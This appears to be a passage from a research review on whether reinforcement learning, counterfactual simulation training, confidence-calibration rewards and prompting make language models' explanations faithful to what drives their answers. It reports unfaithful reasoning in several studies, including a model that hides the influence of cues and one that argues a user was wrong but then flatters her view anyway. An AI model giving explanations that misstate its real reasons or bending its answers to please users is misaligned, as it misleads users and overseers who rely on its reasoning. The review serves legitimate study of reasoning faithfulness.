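After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further with rewards. Some use a reward model, a second network that scores each reply. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, argues that a reward model receives only the text and not the computation behind it, so it can score plausible explanations above faithful ones. Rewarding only correct final answers avoids this particular problem. According to the survey, this training improves faithfulness at first, but the gains then level off.

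Other researchers think that it does harm. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, state that reinforcement learning on correctness alone lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. They take the figure from Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, who inserted a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. To pass, a model has to meet two conditions:

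- Its reasoning and answer agree, both with and without the inserted argument, unless it openly explains why it changed its position.
- The inserted argument changes the position that the model reaches in its reasoning or its answer.

The table shows the percentage of cases that passed for versions of two 7-billion-parameter models. Supervised fine-tuning means training on example answers.

| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
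|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7 | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3 | 50.9 |

The reported fall, from the second row to the last, is about 14 points for MiMo and 10 for Olmo. The benchmark has more than 7,000 items, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But Basu and Chakraborty leave out the third row, where MiMo's developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model and the score hardly changed. The evidence therefore concerns one order of training in two small model families, and it doesn't show that rewarding correct answers always makes reasoning less faithful.

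The scoring may also exaggerate the fall. Suppose a model originally answers B, and the inserted argument supports C. If the model accepts the argument but then answers B without explaining the switch, it fails because its answer contradicts its reasoning, which is a real fault. But under the published formula, a model that points out the flaw and returns to B also fails, because its reasoning and answer both still support B. Reinforcement learning could therefore lower the score partly by making models better at catching errors. This probably isn't the main reason for the fall, since contradictions were the most common failure among the 12 models in the main test.

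Two other studies found results similar to those of Han and colleagues. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that the reasoning of models that read both images and text generally became less faithful during reinforcement learning. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that search agents rewarded only for correct answers often reason unfaithfully even when they are right.

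Basu and Chakraborty's own experiment suggests the opposite. They deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. On maths problems, o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, changed its answer after 87.5 per cent of deletions, while GPT-5.4 did so after 8.8 per cent. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that this kind of reinforcement learning produces faithful reasoning.

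Basu and Chakraborty's figures for o4-mini look unreliable, though. In one test, the model had to say whether a film review was positive or negative, given the review and a single sentence of its earlier reasoning. It gave its original answer only 1.6 per cent of the time, although random guesses would have matched that answer about 50 per cent of the time. Many of its replies probably contained no answer that the scoring program could read, and the program may have counted these as changed answers. When Basu and Chakraborty corrected an earlier problem with the program on one task, the share of deletions that changed Claude Opus's answer fell from 73 to 3.5 per cent.

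### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards the reasons directly. The model answers each question with and without a cue, as in a hint test. A second language model, the simulator, reads the reasoning written with the cue and predicts the answer given without it. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to say that the cue influenced it, trying up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful rewrites more likely and the original reasoning less likely.

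The score combines recall, the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator flags as cue-driven, and specificity, the share of unaffected answers that it does not flag.

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

If the reasoning credited the cue every time, specificity would be zero and so would the score, unlike with a simple count of mentions.

For gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the score rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, recall rose from 12 to 87 per cent while false alarms stayed below 3 per cent. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and says she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her and gave a moral argument. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as it had before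 training.

Training improved the match between reasoning and behaviour, at least for cues of this kind. The improvement carried over to cues and question sets not used in training. A simulator given only the answers got no better, so the gain came from the reasoning. Asking for faithful reasoning in the prompt worked much less well. With Qwen3-235B, the best such prompt scored 25 points lower than training.

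Hase and Potts found a much smaller improvement for cues that argue against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking it as incorrect. In that experiment, the score for these cues rose from 53 to 57 per cent, compared with a rise from 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an answer. This could be a serious limitation for tuning, where much of the useful evidence counts against a value, such as a crashed run or a rise in error.

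A separate version of the training used more general changes, such as asking the same question about a different substance. On two of four question sets, the reasoning became slightly more useful to the simulator for predicting the model's answers. Before training, the reasoning raised the simulator's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Afterwards, the gain was 2.4 points on one set and 3.0 on the other. On the other two sets, the simulator improved because the model's answers became easier to predict, not because the reasoning became more informative. Neither training on cues nor training on general changes helped with the other.

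The method is fairly cheap. A small version, using a 20-billion-parameter model, takes about two and a half hours and $6.25 of computing credit. The method usually lowers accuracy by one or two points. The user also has to be able to retrain the model.

### Training models to state how sure they are

A justification can also mislead by sounding too certain. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues train a model to put a confidence score after each sentence (*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, 2026). The score should match how often the model makes the same claim when it answers the question many times. A claim that appears in nine of ten answers should get about 0.9, whether or not it is true.

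The model must also predict how many of its own scores will be close to the right value. If *P* is its prediction and *G* is the actual share, the quality of this self-assessment is

*Z* = 1 − (*P* − *G*)²

When a reply's confidence scores are more faithful than average, training multiplies that part of its reward signal by 1 + *Z*. If a model predicts 0.9 and the actual share is 0.5, *Z* is 0.84, so the multiplier is 1.84. A perfect prediction gives a multiplier of 2. The table shows how well stated confidence matches consistency, averaged over ten datasets, where 1 is a perfect match.

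| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

GPT-5 scored 0.61 on the same measure with a specially designed prompt. Liu and colleagues report that self-assessment improved on ordinary reinforcement learning by 63 per cent for Qwen, for which the ordinary method had failed, and by 9 per cent for Llama. The training used questions from only one of the ten datasets and didn't reduce accuracy in either model, but it needs many sampled answers per question. The largest models in the study had 8 billion parameters.

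The measure compares what a model writes with what it does on repeated attempts, so the gain is more than a change of tone. But it measures how sure the model is, not why it chose an answer. A tuning model that proposes 0.4 out of habit in every run could truthfully report very high confidence in 0.4, and an engineer could mistake that confidence for strong evidence from the trials.

### Changing the prompt

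Most people who use a tuning model can't retrain it, so a remedy that only required a better prompt would be more practical. In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) used the concept-level test of Matton and colleagues to compare prompts, worked examples and instruction tuning. They tested GPT-4.1-mini and two Llama models on 20 questions about social stereotypes and 20 medical questions.

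The results vary a lot, in no consistent direction. For GPT-4.1-mini, adding ten worked examples lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.49 on the stereotype questions and raised it from 0.17 to 0.21 on the medical ones. One prompt had the model write its reasoning first and then choose an answer from that reasoning in a separate step, which should make the two match. On the stereotype questions, this prompt gave GPT-4.1-mini its lowest score, 0.25.

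With only 20 questions, almost none of these differences is reliable. The 90 per cent interval runs from 0.32 to 0.91 for the score of 0.61, and from −0.06 to 0.54 for the score of 0.25. Instruction tuning appeared to raise the smaller Llama model's score on medical questions from 0.02 to 0.29, but this gain is also uncertain. McMillan and colleagues warn that it may partly reflect a better ability to follow instructions, which makes the explanations easier to score without making them more faithful.

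The study's most interesting prompt hides key facts behind placeholders. The model selects the facts it needs, then answers with only those revealed. Facts that stay hidden can't influence the answer, so the selection limits what could have driven the decision. A tuning harness could hide past trials in the same way. In this study, the method didn't clearly raise the faithfulness score, and the larger Llama model's accuracy on medical questions fell from 78 to 61 per cent.

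Basu and Chakraborty asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step of its reasoning was necessary. The model wrote more steps, about 18 instead of 12, but the share that affected its answer rose only slightly, from 14.1 to 15.4 per cent. It justified every step, although it could have done without most of them. Gema and colleagues' instruction to name the source of every piece of information had similarly mixed results.

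### Rewarding the use of evidence

Some training methods described as improving faithfulness instead train models to give reasoning that the evidence supports. *FaithRL* (2026) rewards individual reasoning steps on questions that require several facts. Compared with earlier methods, it reduced hallucinations by 4.7 percentage points and raised correctness by 1.6. *Beyond Correctness* adds a reward when a search agent's reasoning follows from the information it retrieved.

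Such methods could plausibly reduce invented or misread measurements, and a tuning log would make the rewards easy to calculate. But the methods wouldn't reveal whether a correctly cited measurement influenced the choice. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) proposes separate rewards for reasoning that a reader can check and reasoning that affects the answer.

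Basu and Chakraborty also propose rewarding models for reasoning steps that change the answer when removed. They tried this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and report a higher average reward than other methods achieved. But they didn't rerun their faithfulness test after training, so the experiment doesn't show that the reasoning became more faithful.

### Applying the remedies to tuning

Hase and Potts, Liu and colleagues, and McMillan and colleagues tested their remedies mainly on exam questions, short judgements and maths problems, and none of them tested models that choose settings from measured results. Tuning researchers have tried safeguards such as log profiles and predictions made before each run, but these mostly help with claims about the system being tuned. Plunkett and colleagues' introspection training comes closer because it taught models to report numerical weights,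 but those models had no feedback to learn from.

Counterfactual simulation training could be adapted fairly easily. A model would read a history of trials and choose between two configurations, say 0.4 and 0.8, then choose again after the researchers changed one score. The simulator would read the model's first rationale and predict the second choice. The test set should include systems that the model hadn't tuned in training, and many results that count against a value.

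The reward would also have to depend on how well the model tunes. A model that always picked 0.4 would be perfectly predictable, and "I prefer values near 0.4" would faithfully explain its choices, but it would be useless for tuning. Training for both faithfulness and performance may be difficult. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training that rewarded only correctness or only faithfulness could improve the one it rewarded. When training rewarded both equally, models often did worse than the untrained model on accuracy and on a measure of faithfulness.
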